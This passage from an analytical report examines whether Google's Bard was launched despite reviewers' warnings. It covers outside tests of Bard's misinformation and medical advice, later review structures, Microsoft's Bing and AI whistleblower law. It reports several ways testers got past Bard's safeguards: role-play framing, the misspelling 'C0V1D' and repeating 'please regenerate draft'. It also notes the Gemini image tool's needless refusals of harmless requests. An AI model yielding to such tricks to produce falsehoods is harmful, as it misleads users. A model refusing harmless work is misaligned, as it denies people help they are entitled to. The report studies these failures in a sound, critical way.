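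This could be consistent with the April reports if the reviewers had asked Google to delay the launch until it had tested Bard further. But that is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Google launched Bard less than three weeks after the reviewers submitted their evaluation, and the company-wide test was already under way by then. Either the extra testing was short or the recommendations came from an earlier stage of the review.

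Google also wrote that it released generative AI products only after they had incorporated "recommended or conditional mitigations". A recommendation not to release a product isn't a mitigation, so Google could add every filter and warning its reviewers asked for, launch against their advice, and still follow this rule.

The missing test results matter more. Doshi told the Senate that hundreds of employees had volunteered before the release to try to make Bard break Google's policies. According to the system card, Google's teams also wrote large sets of hostile questions and questions on sensitive subjects, and measured how often Bard gave an unsafe answer. The Trust and Safety team then checked whether those rates met Google's "launch goals". Elsewhere in the report, Google wrote that its test data should include innocent questions that produce harmful answers. The diving complaint describes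 such a case.

Google says it measured how often Bard failed, which the leaked comments can't show, but it published neither the rates nor the goals. The closest thing to a result in the system card is that Google's methods had dealt with "a majority" of the harmful text cases it identified in Gemini Pro. That could mean 51% or 99%, and Gemini Pro did not power Bard until December. Google also published a technical report on PaLM 2, but that model too came after the launch.

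Google said that its safety strategy and classifiers were confidential, and that disclosing them could put users and the public at risk. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a filter, which people could use to evade it, but a weak reason to withhold a failure rate. If, hypothetically, 2% of Bard's answers about risky sports had been dangerous, publishing that figure would have helped divers far more than attackers.

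Google had been more open a year earlier about Imagen, its image generator. Its 2022 report described the reviewers' concerns, how researchers tested the model, and which biases led Google not to release it. The public had little need of the warning because it couldn't use Imagen at the time. Google published no comparable findings for Bard, which anyone in the United States or Britain could sign up to try.

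## How Bard performed in outside tests

Google never published how often Bard failed the company's own tests, but outsiders began testing it within days of the launch. Their results strongly support the employees who called Bard unreliable. The evidence that it was dangerous is weaker, partly because nobody seems to have published a test of Bard on diving or flying, the subjects of the employees' worst complaints.

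Google replaced Bard's model twice in its first nine months, so outside testers did not all use the same model. The journalists who reviewed Bard at launch and the two groups that studied misinformation that spring used a version close to the one employees had tested. Nearly all the academic researchers tested Bard after Google switched from LaMDA to PaLM 2 in May 2023.

### Attempts to make Bard write falsehoods

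On 5 April 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published one of the first large tests of Bard, *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat*. Its researchers listed 100 false and harmful narratives on nine themes, including climate change, vaccines and antisemitism. They spent up to 15 minutes trying different prompts for each narrative, then recorded a prompt and Bard's answer. An answer failed if it contained false content without a disclaimer, was mixed if it contained false content with a disclaimer, and passed if it contained nothing false. Bard failed on 78 narratives, had mixed results on 18 and passed on 4.

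In one failure, Bard wrote a 227-word monologue denying the Holocaust that claimed a photograph of a starving girl in a concentration camp showed a paid actress. Bard failed on all ten climate narratives and 19 of the 20 conspiracy theories, but on only half of the ten vaccine narratives and half of the ten about racism.

When the researchers asked simple questions about these narratives, Bard usually refused to answer or disagreed with the falsehood. They had more success getting it to repeat the falsehoods when they told it to play a character or spelled Covid-19 as "C0V1D". *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) describes one case in which they asked Bard to imagine writing a fantasy book about a government that invents an illness, and it produced a paragraph insisting that the illness was fake. A novelist might make the same request, but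 the group worried that someone would post such a paragraph as fact. Its head of research, Callum Hood, told Fortune that bad actors would try any number of ways to get such material out of Bard.

So the 78% figure measures how easily a determined person could get past Bard's safeguards, not how often it misled ordinary users. The repeated attempts also make it hard to interpret. Suppose each prompt had only a 10% chance of producing false text, and a researcher tried one a minute for 15 minutes. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be

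1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%.

Bard could therefore have resisted nine attempts in ten and still got almost the same score. The group didn't report how many prompts it tried on each narrative.

A second test makes that charitable explanation less likely, because Bard evidently didn't need 15 minutes of coaxing to write false text. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave Bard 100 simply worded requests for content about known falsehoods. Bard wrote misleading essays on 76 of them and debunked the rest, according to a Bloomberg article of 4 April that TechCentral republished. One essay claimed that Covid-19 vaccines contained microchips so that elites could track people.

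OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-4, did worse in March 2023, producing false text on all 100 of NewsGuard's narratives. NewsGuard repeated the test in August with a random sample of 100 myths, and ChatGPT wrote false text on 98 of them and Bard on 80. Bard's rise from 76 to 80 could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, but the new model brought no visible improvement. Bard was safer than its main competitor on this test but still failed about three times in four. Employees could truthfully have told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than other chatbots, and a reviewer could still reasonably have called it unfit for release.

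Google told Fortune that it would act against hateful, violent or dangerous content, and that users' attempts to push Bard's limits would help improve the chatbot.

These tests are more relevant to the worries Gennai's staff had about false information and harassment than to the leaked complaint about scuba diving, because someone who asks for an essay denying the Holocaust already knows what it will argue.

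### Reviews at launch

Journalists who tried Bard in its first week mostly found it dull. Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot* collected several of their reviews. Vox found Bard drier and less controversial than Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Bard refused to tell reporters from The Verge how to make mustard gas, and it refused to write for a Bloomberg reporter in the voice of someone who believed that the Sandy Hook school shooting was staged. About two weeks later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a Bard answer calling the shooting a hoax, so the earlier refusal was weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

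A Google employee who had tested Bard told Vox that they didn't know anyone who had got it to say "unhinged things", but that it would state falsehoods or copy text word for word. This account matches those of the angrier testers on accuracy, but describes a less alarming product.

The Associated Press reporter who found Bard tamer than Bing also found plenty of errors. Liedtke (2023), in *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, wrote that Bard named the wrong university for his degree and listed jobs at three newspapers where he had never worked. He then asked for a story about Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the failed blood-testing company Theranos. One of Bard's three drafts stated that she was convicted on every charge. The jury actually convicted her on four, acquitted her on four and could not agree on three. Another draft described the convictions correctly but omitted the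 acquittals.

Reviewers disagreed on whether Bard was worse than its competitors:

- The reviewer for Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on* asked Bard and Bing for a 30-minute workout and couldn't decide which had done better. Bard's instructions for a leg raise were "confusing at best", but the likeliest consequence was a bad workout.
- Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT vs Google Bard* reported that both chatbots repeated the telescope error from Google's February advertisement.
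- TechRadar's *Hands on* judged Bard less reliable than Bing because its sources were unclear.
- The Verge compared Bard with Bing and ChatGPT in March on requests such as holiday tips and mortgage calculations, and Bard came last. beSpacific's *AI chatbots compared* reprinted part of that article.

By December 2023, after Google had moved Bard to its Gemini model, The Verge found Bard nearly as good as the paid version of ChatGPT. APH Networks excerpted the article in *Google’s ChatGPT competitor Bard is nearly as good*.

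Reviewers could compare tone and convenience in a few hours, but they asked too few questions to estimate how often Bard gave wrong answers. They also tended to ask about things they could check immediately, such as their own careers. None of the reviews mentioned here included a question where a wrong answer could kill the user.

### Invented references and exam scores

Bard did worst against its competitors in a test of references. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) took 11 published reviews of research on a common shoulder injury, gave each chatbot the original reviewers' criteria, and asked it to find suitable clinical trials. They counted a reference as a hallucination if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

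In one test, the 13 July 2023 version of Bard gave researchers 104 references, 95 (91%) of which were hallucinations. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. None of Bard's nine genuine references appeared in the original reviews used for comparison. Bard sometimes seemed to produce variations of the same title. In one answer, four of five titles began with the same phrase about preventing bleeding in keyhole surgery.

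Chelli and colleagues tried two versions of each request, one of which demanded a minimum number of papers, and kept the response with more references. That may have encouraged all three models to pad their lists. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, published in 2026, found that every general-purpose chatbot it tested still invented some citations.

Bard came much closer to its competitors on medical exam questions. Morreel, Verhoeven and Mathysen (2024) gave six chatbots 95 multiple-choice questions from the University of Antwerp's medical licensing exam in *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, testing Bard on 12–14 June 2023. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared the models on exams from several countries in *Performance of ChatGPT and Bard on the medical licensing examinations*. *Evaluating the Use of ChatGPT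 3.5 and Bard as Self-Assessment Tools* covered short written answers about eye medicine, including 169 on specific tasks. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly or, for eye medicine, the share of available points.

| Test | Bard | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp licensing exam | 61% | 67% | 76% |
| British exam for doctors trained abroad | 54% | 80% | 87% |
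| Hong Kong licensing exam | 72% | 68% | 90% |
| Chinese national licensing exam | 61% | 60% | 70% |
| Eye medicine, short answers | 89% | 90% | Not tested |

Bard trailed GPT-4 in every test, but it sometimes matched the free ChatGPT, and in Antwerp its score equalled the medical students' average. *Comparative analysis of ChatGPT and Gemini (Bard) in medical inquiry*, which pooled results from 11 specialties, gave average accuracies of 87% for ChatGPT and 71% for Google's chatbot. These figures are consistent with Bard being somewhat behind its competitors rather than far more dangerous than them.

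Bard's high average score in eye medicine also hid serious mistakes. It earned 89% of the points, but the researchers judged 29 of its 169 answers, about one in six, so wrong that they were unsuitable for teaching students. ChatGPT had 31 such answers. Each answer could earn up to three points, and Bard lost only 58 points in total, so its 29 unsuitable answers must still have earned at least one point each on average.

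### Medical and emergency advice

The claim that Bard was dangerous depends more on the kind of mistakes it made than on how many. Twenty of the Antwerp questions included a "fatal" option, an answer that would endanger the patient. The five other chatbots each chose one fatal option. Bard chose none, although it had the lowest score of the six and hallucinated in 22% of its answers, against 7% for Bing and GPT-4. A chatbot that picked the fatal option one time in 20 would have a 36% chance of avoiding it on all 20 questions, so Bard may have avoided the fatal options by luck.

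Bard also initially refused to answer 13 of the questions. Morreel and colleagues discovered by accident that the prompt "please regenerate draft" could get around a refusal. After up to five attempts, Bard answered nine of the 13, seven of them correctly. A patient who kept asking might have bypassed the safeguard unintentionally.

The test closest to the employees' complaint about lethal advice dates from May 2023, the month Google changed Bard's model. Researchers asked Bard and Bing 20 times each what to do if someone is not breathing, then compared the answers with a checklist based on British resuscitation guidelines. On average, 11% of Bard's answers and about 10% of Bing's fully met a given checklist item, which is not a meaningful difference. Most answers left out essentials such as starting chest compressions early and fetching a defibrillator. Eleven of Bard's 20 answers also included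 plausible-sounding but nonsensical instructions.

That result supports the internal warnings better than any result from the misinformation tests, because the question was innocent, a wrong answer could be fatal, and the failures recurred when the researchers asked again. But it covers only one question and doesn't show that Bard was worse than the chatbot Microsoft had already released.

Six months later, doctors found similar problems over a wider range of emergencies. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024) asked the free versions of Bard, ChatGPT, Bing and Claude ten questions in late November 2023. They worded the questions as patients would, on subjects from chest pain to a bad cold, and five emergency physicians graded each chatbot's first answer. The share of ratings in which the physicians reported dangerous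 information ranged from 5% for a cold to 35% for a sore throat and for back pain. The difference between the chatbots was not statistically significant.

With four chatbots and five physicians, each condition had only 20 ratings, so 5% means one physician objected to one answer. The physicians agreed only moderately. Some of their examples are debatable. They called it dangerous to start resuscitation without checking for a pulse, but first-aid guidelines generally tell untrained bystanders not to spend time looking for one. Even so, the most dangerous advice concerned complaints as common as a sore throat, and Google's formula for risk included frequency as well as severity.

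Bad advice about mixing medicines can also do serious harm. *Large language models facilitating modern molecular biology and novel drug development*, a review article, describes a comparison between Bard and Lexicomp, a standard database of drug interactions. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

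Bard's ratings of how risky the drug combinations were had a kappa of 0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if chance alone would produce agreement on 50% of drug pairs, a kappa of 0.01 would mean agreement on 50.5%. Kappa doesn't show whether Bard missed dangerous combinations or warned people about harmless ones, and only the first mistake is likely to cause a harmful drug interaction. In a separate comparison of ChatGPT, Bard and Bing, Bing was the most accurate, at 79%.

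Bard had caught up with ChatGPT on at least some subjects by the time Google renamed it Gemini. On 5 February 2024, three days before the name change, researchers asked both chatbots questions from stroke survivors and their carers. *Use of large language model-based chatbots in managing the rehabilitation concerns* reports that 76% of the grades markers gave Bard were satisfactory, compared with 66% of ChatGPT's. The two tied on accuracy. Both always told users to consult a healthcare provider, but ChatGPT invented a support group and Bard invented a financial support scheme.

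### Diving and flying

No test of Bard covered diving or flying, so the employees' two most specific complaints remain unconfirmed. Divers do consider chatbots in general hazardous. In Alert Diver's *Can AI make you a better diver, or put you at risk?*, the technical diver Dubravka Vejnović warns that using one to calculate decompression, the gradual ascent that lets dissolved gas leave a diver's body safely, can be fatal. She also notes that chatbots tend to agree with the user. Someone who asks whether it is okay to dive with a cold might get a balanced answer when the safe answer is no.

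Vejnović lists false claims she has seen on social media. One is that rebreathers, which recycle a diver's exhaled gas, eliminate the risk of decompression sickness. She didn't test Bard, and she doesn't show which chatbot, if any, wrote each claim. Her article makes the employee's complaint plausible but can't confirm it.

The best evidence on flying comes from tests of much newer models. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested six of them on 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions, and they answered between 74% and 89% correctly. When the same models had to carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, their success rates ranged from 12% to 59%. Two models with similar scores on the questions had cockpit success rates that differed more than twofold.

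Operating a simulator is harder in some ways than telling a person how to land, so these percentages don't apply to Bard. But if models from 2026 often fail at emergency procedures, it is easy to believe that a model from early 2023 gave advice that would crash a plane. Given the gap between the two scores, a good result for Bard on an aviation quiz would not have disproved the complaint.

### Harm outside the tests

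In December 2023 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, told a federal court in New York that he had used Bard to look for legal cases and passed them to his own lawyer, who cited them in a filing. Bard had invented three of the cases. Cohen said he had thought Bard was a powerful search engine, a misunderstanding that Google's executives had tried to prevent.

The court could trace the false citations because it had them in writing and could look them up. Physical injuries would be much harder to connect to Bard. After a diving accident, investigators can often recover the depth and ascent speed from a dive computer, but they have no particular reason to ask where the diver got the plan. The researchers who graded Bard's medical advice didn't follow anyone who acted on it, so their results don't show whether its bad answers injured anyone.

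Even a complete absence of injuries would say little about whether Google took an acceptable risk. Suppose 10,000 people asked Bard a question about diving safety and one answer in ten was dangerous. If one in 50 of the people who received a dangerous answer acted on it, and one in 100 of those came to harm, the expected number of injuries would be

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2.

On these invented figures, Bard would have given 1,000 people dangerous advice, with about an 82% chance that nobody got hurt. Users' caution and luck would have prevented the injuries, and Google's leaders could not count on either when they approved the launch. Conversely, a single injury would not prove the decision reckless if millions of people had used Bard safely.

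### Google's later models

All of these scores for Bard are out of date because Google has since replaced the models behind them. Other chatbot tests also age quickly. The BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of five chatbots, including Gemini, that was published in 2026 but used versions from February 2025. Experts found problems in half of the answers. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers deliberately worded their prompts to push the models towards misinformation or bad advice, so that figure, too, overstates how often an ordinary user would get a problematic answer.

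*Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, a 2026 comparison, scored five chatbots from 0 to 3 on how well their answers to 20 questions matched medical guidelines. Gemini came last with an average of 1.49, while ChatGPT came first with 2.63. None of the answers contained harmful advice or directly contradicted the guidelines. Gemini lost points largely by leaving out key information. Omissions are a milder fault than invented instructions, but they are not always harmless. In 2023, Yau and colleagues recorded answers about opioid overdoses that never mentioned naloxone, the drug that reverses them.

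## What happened to the review team, and how other launches compare

By the time researchers published most of the academic tests of Bard, Google had broken up the team whose two reviewers had advised against releasing the chatbot. Jen Gennai left her post as head of the Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, a departure Digital Watch called sudden. Google moved 90% of her staff to trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse and harmful content. Wired counted about 30 people on the team, which would mean about 27 moved.

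Google said the team's work would continue and that the change put responsible AI at the centre of its trust and safety efforts, but it gave few details of how the reviews would work. Employees questioned whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. Some had feared since 2022, when the team moved to the compliance office, that reviews would protect the company more than its users.

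The workload supports Google's explanation. The team of 30 reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023, about 17 per person, and most reviews presumably needed several people. Google had also said in its report for that year that it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles work across functions, so the break-up fitted its stated policy.

The employees' worry was also reasonable, since a separate team with its own director can disagree with other departments more easily than the same people can from inside one of them. But in Bard's case, having a separate team didn't guarantee that an objection reached Google's top executives, because, according to the Times, the team's own director removed it.

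There is no good evidence that Google broke up the team to punish it for opposing Bard. The reorganisation came ten months later, and the team also lost the director who had defended the launch.

### Who approves a launch now

In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, which became responsible for the company's most advanced models. A revised version of the technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes two levels of review. A DeepMind team assessed each model's likely benefits and harms, and the division's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment. A Google AI Principles team then assessed each product that used the model, such as Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the chatbot formerly called Bard.

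Testing at both levels makes sense for a problem like the diving advice. Testing the model shows whether it gets the ascent rate wrong, and testing the product shows whether a filter or warning stops the error from reaching a diver.

DeepMind also had a group outside the development team run what it called assurance evaluations, using test questions hidden from the developers. A model trained on the test questions can learn those answers without becoming any safer. The company-wide test of Bard couldn't have served as this kind of evaluation, because Google collected employees' corrections to improve the product.

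The list of harms had also grown. DeepMind's engineers wrote training examples for about 20 types of harm, including unfounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. This list comes closer to covering the diving complaint than the 2023 content policy did. In tests of text answers, medical advice and harassment had the most room for improvement, but Google gave no failure rates for either.

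Google published more about its company-wide test of Gemini Advanced than about Bard's. Tens of thousands of employees entered 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours. Google received only about 190 survey responses, so it knew much more about what employees typed than about what they thought of the answers.

The council's role was advisory. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later model, says the council gives guidance during development and "informs release decisions". Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) says executives with expertise in responsible AI make the decision, considering the test results, safeguards and risks. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Central experts review the risks of products separately, and some products also go to forums for particular kinds of application.

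| Period | Who assessed the risks | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | Two members of the Responsible Innovation team | Senior leaders, probably the Advanced Technology Review Council |
| Gemini, early 2024 | DeepMind's team and council for models, the AI Principles team for products | Not specified |
| February 2025 | Testing teams for models and products | Executives with expertise in responsible AI |
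| February 2026 | Testing teams and central expert reviewers | DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models, separate reviews for products |

Google has also set up an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The council advises on long-term risks and opportunities, so it would be unlikely to consider a complaint about one chatbot's diving advice.

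The 2026 system is clearer than the one that reviewed Bard because a named forum now approves models. In its description of the forum, Google doesn't name the members or say whether reviewers' written objections must reach them unedited. Whether objections reached decision-makers unedited was the main problem in the dispute over Bard, and the forum solves it only if its members see what the reviewers wrote.

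### Microsoft and Bing

Microsoft was also warned about the chatbot it added to Bing six weeks before Google opened Bard. Its ethicists and other employees had written that the technology behind the planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, according to the Times article on the dispute at Google. Semafor reported that early testers had complained about the chatbot, which Microsoft called Sydney internally. OpenAI, which supplied the model, warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

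The word "ignored" in that headline is an inference from Microsoft's decision to go ahead. But a company can read a warning, make some changes and still release the product. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature with earlier models in India in late 2020, and that it had used what it learned there in its work on the new Bing.

Microsoft also cut one of its ethics teams. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. On 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told them it was eliminating the team.

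Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company could do to society. He said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same".

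This recording is better evidence than the one of Gennai, who was recalling another executive's words, because Montgomery was telling the people affected about his own instructions. But he was explaining why most of them would have new jobs, not ordering anyone to keep quiet about risks.

Microsoft replied that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. In the same statement, quoted by Meyer (2023) in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, the company praised the team's "trailblazing work". Platformer counted three groups still working on responsible AI. A former employee said that product teams would not know how to apply the principles, and that the ethics and society team's job had been to show them.

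When Google reorganised ten months later, it gave much the same reason, that the work would continue elsewhere in the company. Its employees had some reason to doubt this, because Montgomery had assured his team at Microsoft in October that it wasn't going away but "evolving", and the team was eliminated five months later.

#### Competition or Google's own problems

Competition explains Google's hurry to launch Bard better than factors peculiar to Google, such as the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell or the habits of one director. Microsoft didn't share that history, but it also had warnings, impatient leaders and a shrinking ethics team, and it also launched.

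The two companies were hurrying for different reasons. Microsoft cut the team in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't have been reacting to that product's success. It had invested heavily in OpenAI and saw a chance to take business from Google, while Google risked losing that business. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion in annual revenue.

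But competition alone doesn't force a company to release a product. Google held back its image generator, Imagen, in 2022 despite its rivals. The most obvious difference the following winter was that ChatGPT and Bing threatened Google's main business, search, which rival image generators had never done.

Two companies are a small sample, especially when they were racing each other. A better test would include a company with a similar chatbot and no rival close behind it, but there wasn't an obvious one in early 2023. The comparison also doesn't address the narrower accusation against Gennai, since nobody has reported that a Microsoft manager removed a recommendation from a risk evaluation. Competition may explain why Google wanted to launch, but it may not explain why Gennai edited the document.

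### The Gemini image generator

In early February 2024, within weeks of Gennai's departure, Google added a feature to its chatbot that generated images of people. Reviewers had asked for more time before the release. Google switched the feature off three weeks after releasing it because of a fault the reviewers had not predicted.

The chatbot depicted America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, Fortune (2024) reported, and some users couldn't get it to produce an image of a white man. Sundar Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff, according to Big Technology.

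Raghavan (2024), the executive who had sent employees the instructions for testing Bard, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog wouldn't always see one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical periods. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

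The 2024 feature ran on Imagen 2. Google had kept the previous model off the market in 2022, partly because it was biased towards lighter skin. After that warning, Google tried to correct this kind of bias, but the feature failed because Google applied the correction where it didn't belong.

An average score could easily have hidden this. Suppose testers gave the feature 1,000 requests, 950 for ordinary subjects such as "a doctor" and 50 for people in a particular historical setting. If it showed a range of people every time, it would fail only the 50 historical requests and score 95%, well above the 80 or 85% that Gennai had suggested might be enough for fairness.

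An outsider quoted in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* guessed that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do that work properly in the time available. But the feature had been public for nearly three weeks before the scandal, so Google might have found nothing if it had delayed the launch briefly to run more of the same tests. It probably would have found the problem if it had used the delay to ask historians and teachers to try the feature.

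Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never produce embarrassing or offensive results. Pichai made a similar point in a note to employees, quoted by Allyn (2024) for NPR: "No AI is perfect". Big Technology reported in late 2025 that Google had since worked faster and made fewer mistakes, which insiders attributed to the tone of Pichai's memo and his organisational changes. If they are right, speed was not the whole problem in 2023 and 2024. But insiders have reason to praise their own company, and a year without a scandal could partly be luck.

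### Whether the warnings came true

| Launch | What people warned about beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Disinformation and weaker critical thinking (employees), inaccurate or bizarre answers (OpenAI) | Bizarre and hostile answers within days |
| Bard, March 2023 | Unreliable answers and dangerous advice | Outside tests confirmed the unreliability, and some found dangerous medical advice |
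| Gemini images of people, February 2024 | Reviewers wanted more time | Historically absurd images and needless refusals |

OpenAI's warning about Bing was the most accurate. It described the kind of answer reporters soon got from the chatbot. OpenAI had built the model and had presumably seen it behave this way. The Microsoft employees' fears about critical thinking concerned slow changes in society, which no product review could have confirmed or refuted by the end of the month.

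In a fourth case, Microsoft's ethics and society team wrote a memo in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, a separate product that generates pictures. The team's tests showed that a prompt with little more than an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from that artist's work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where those artists could sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before the launch, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. This warning is harder to judge as a prediction because the team had already produced such images. The open question was how much the copying would harm artists.

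In these cases, people who said a product wasn't ready were usually right, though predictions of exactly what would go wrong had mixed results. This is a reason to take a reviewer's request for more time seriously even when they can't describe the failure, because the time is partly for finding faults that nobody has thought of.

The public record makes the reviewers look more accurate than they were, because reporters look for ignored warnings after a launch goes badly. Suppose reviewers had asked to delay 50 of Google's 500 projects in 2023, and five of those 50 then failed in public. Reporters would have had five stories about warnings that came true, even though 90% of the delays would have prevented no public failure. Google has never published how often its reviewers objected, so nobody outside the company can work out the real proportion.

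### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing report

A reviewer's warning matters less if outsiders can check a product's test results themselves. In July 2023, Google and other companies told the White House they would publish reports on major new models, including safety tests and important limitations. Google made similar promises in October 2023, under a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, and in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul.

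Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without such a report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of all three promises. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had run development and assurance evaluations before releasing the model, and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later. The spokesperson didn't answer questions about whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

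Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said nobody would bring a car or plane to market first and look into its safety later. Google said it had tested the model, and her comparison fits a company that skipped its tests better than one that delayed publishing the results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that if companies can't keep even their own promises about transparency, they are releasing models too quickly. His criticism applies whether or not Google had tested the model.

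OpenAI had also published its report on a research tool weeks after releasing it, and critics found Meta's report on its Llama 4 model too short. Google had published a technical report on Gemini 2.5 by July, less than four months after the launch. That was a shorter delay than for Bard, whose users had waited about nine months for a system card that covered a different model. But in March 2023, Google had not yet promised anyone a report.

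In both cases, while people were deciding whether to trust the product, their only evidence that the company had tested its safety was the company's word.

### What the law protects

California's newer AI law makes some of those promises legal requirements and protects some employees who raise concerns, but it would have done little for those worried about Bard's diving advice.

Before 2026, a reviewer in California had to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It forbids employers to retaliate against employees who tell the government or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't cover dangers to the public that break no law. For example, a chatbot that gives bad advice about decompression may be dangerous without being illegal.

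SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, extends protection to some warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January, the Institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, so even Google's status was uncertain.

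The danger also has to be catastrophic. California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
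- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The diving complaint fails both parts of the definition. If a chatbot's wrong ascent rate killed 200 divers in separate accidents, no single accident would come near the threshold. The complaint about landing a plane could meet the threshold, because one crash can kill more than 50 people. But a passenger who follows bad instructions is still flying the plane, and a wrong answer to a sincere question probably isn't any of the three kinds of conduct in the definition.

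The protection for warnings about catastrophic risk applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute thinks this wording could cover most staff whose work relates to AI safety, or only a few specialists. Contractors, whom Google had used to test Bard, have no protection. An analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among the changes to the bill.

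All employees can report a violation of SB 53, such as a large developer failing to follow its own published safety framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A reviewer could use this if a company hid an objection about biological weapons, but not if a system card left out an objection about everyday advice, unless the omission broke some other law.

The text of California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for the warnings it covers. A channel like this could have helped Bard's reviewers. According to Tech Policy Press, the company must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. A reviewer's warning could therefore reach the board without going through the reviewer's manager.

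The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. An employee who sues can also seek damages, a court order and legal fees, which are probably a stronger deterrent. The law protects only reports made to listed recipients, chiefly the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. Journalists aren't on the list, so these provisions wouldn't have protected whoever gave Bloomberg the screenshots.

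New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted a version that City & State (2025) described as essentially a rewrite based on California's law. The act may not protect employees at all. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment removed the original bill's whistleblower protections, but AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists protections for employees who report safety concerns among the amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. Legislators may have restored the protections, or the wiki may be wrong. MultiState's account of the original clause is more specific, but it covers an earlier stage of the bill.

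For warnings about a chatbot's everyday advice, New York's older employment law is more useful than either AI law. According to the Institute, it protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to one person and nobody has broken a law. A reviewer employed in New York who warned that a chatbot was likely to kill a diver would have a reasonable claim to protection, while a colleague in California would first have to find a law that the chatbot had violated.
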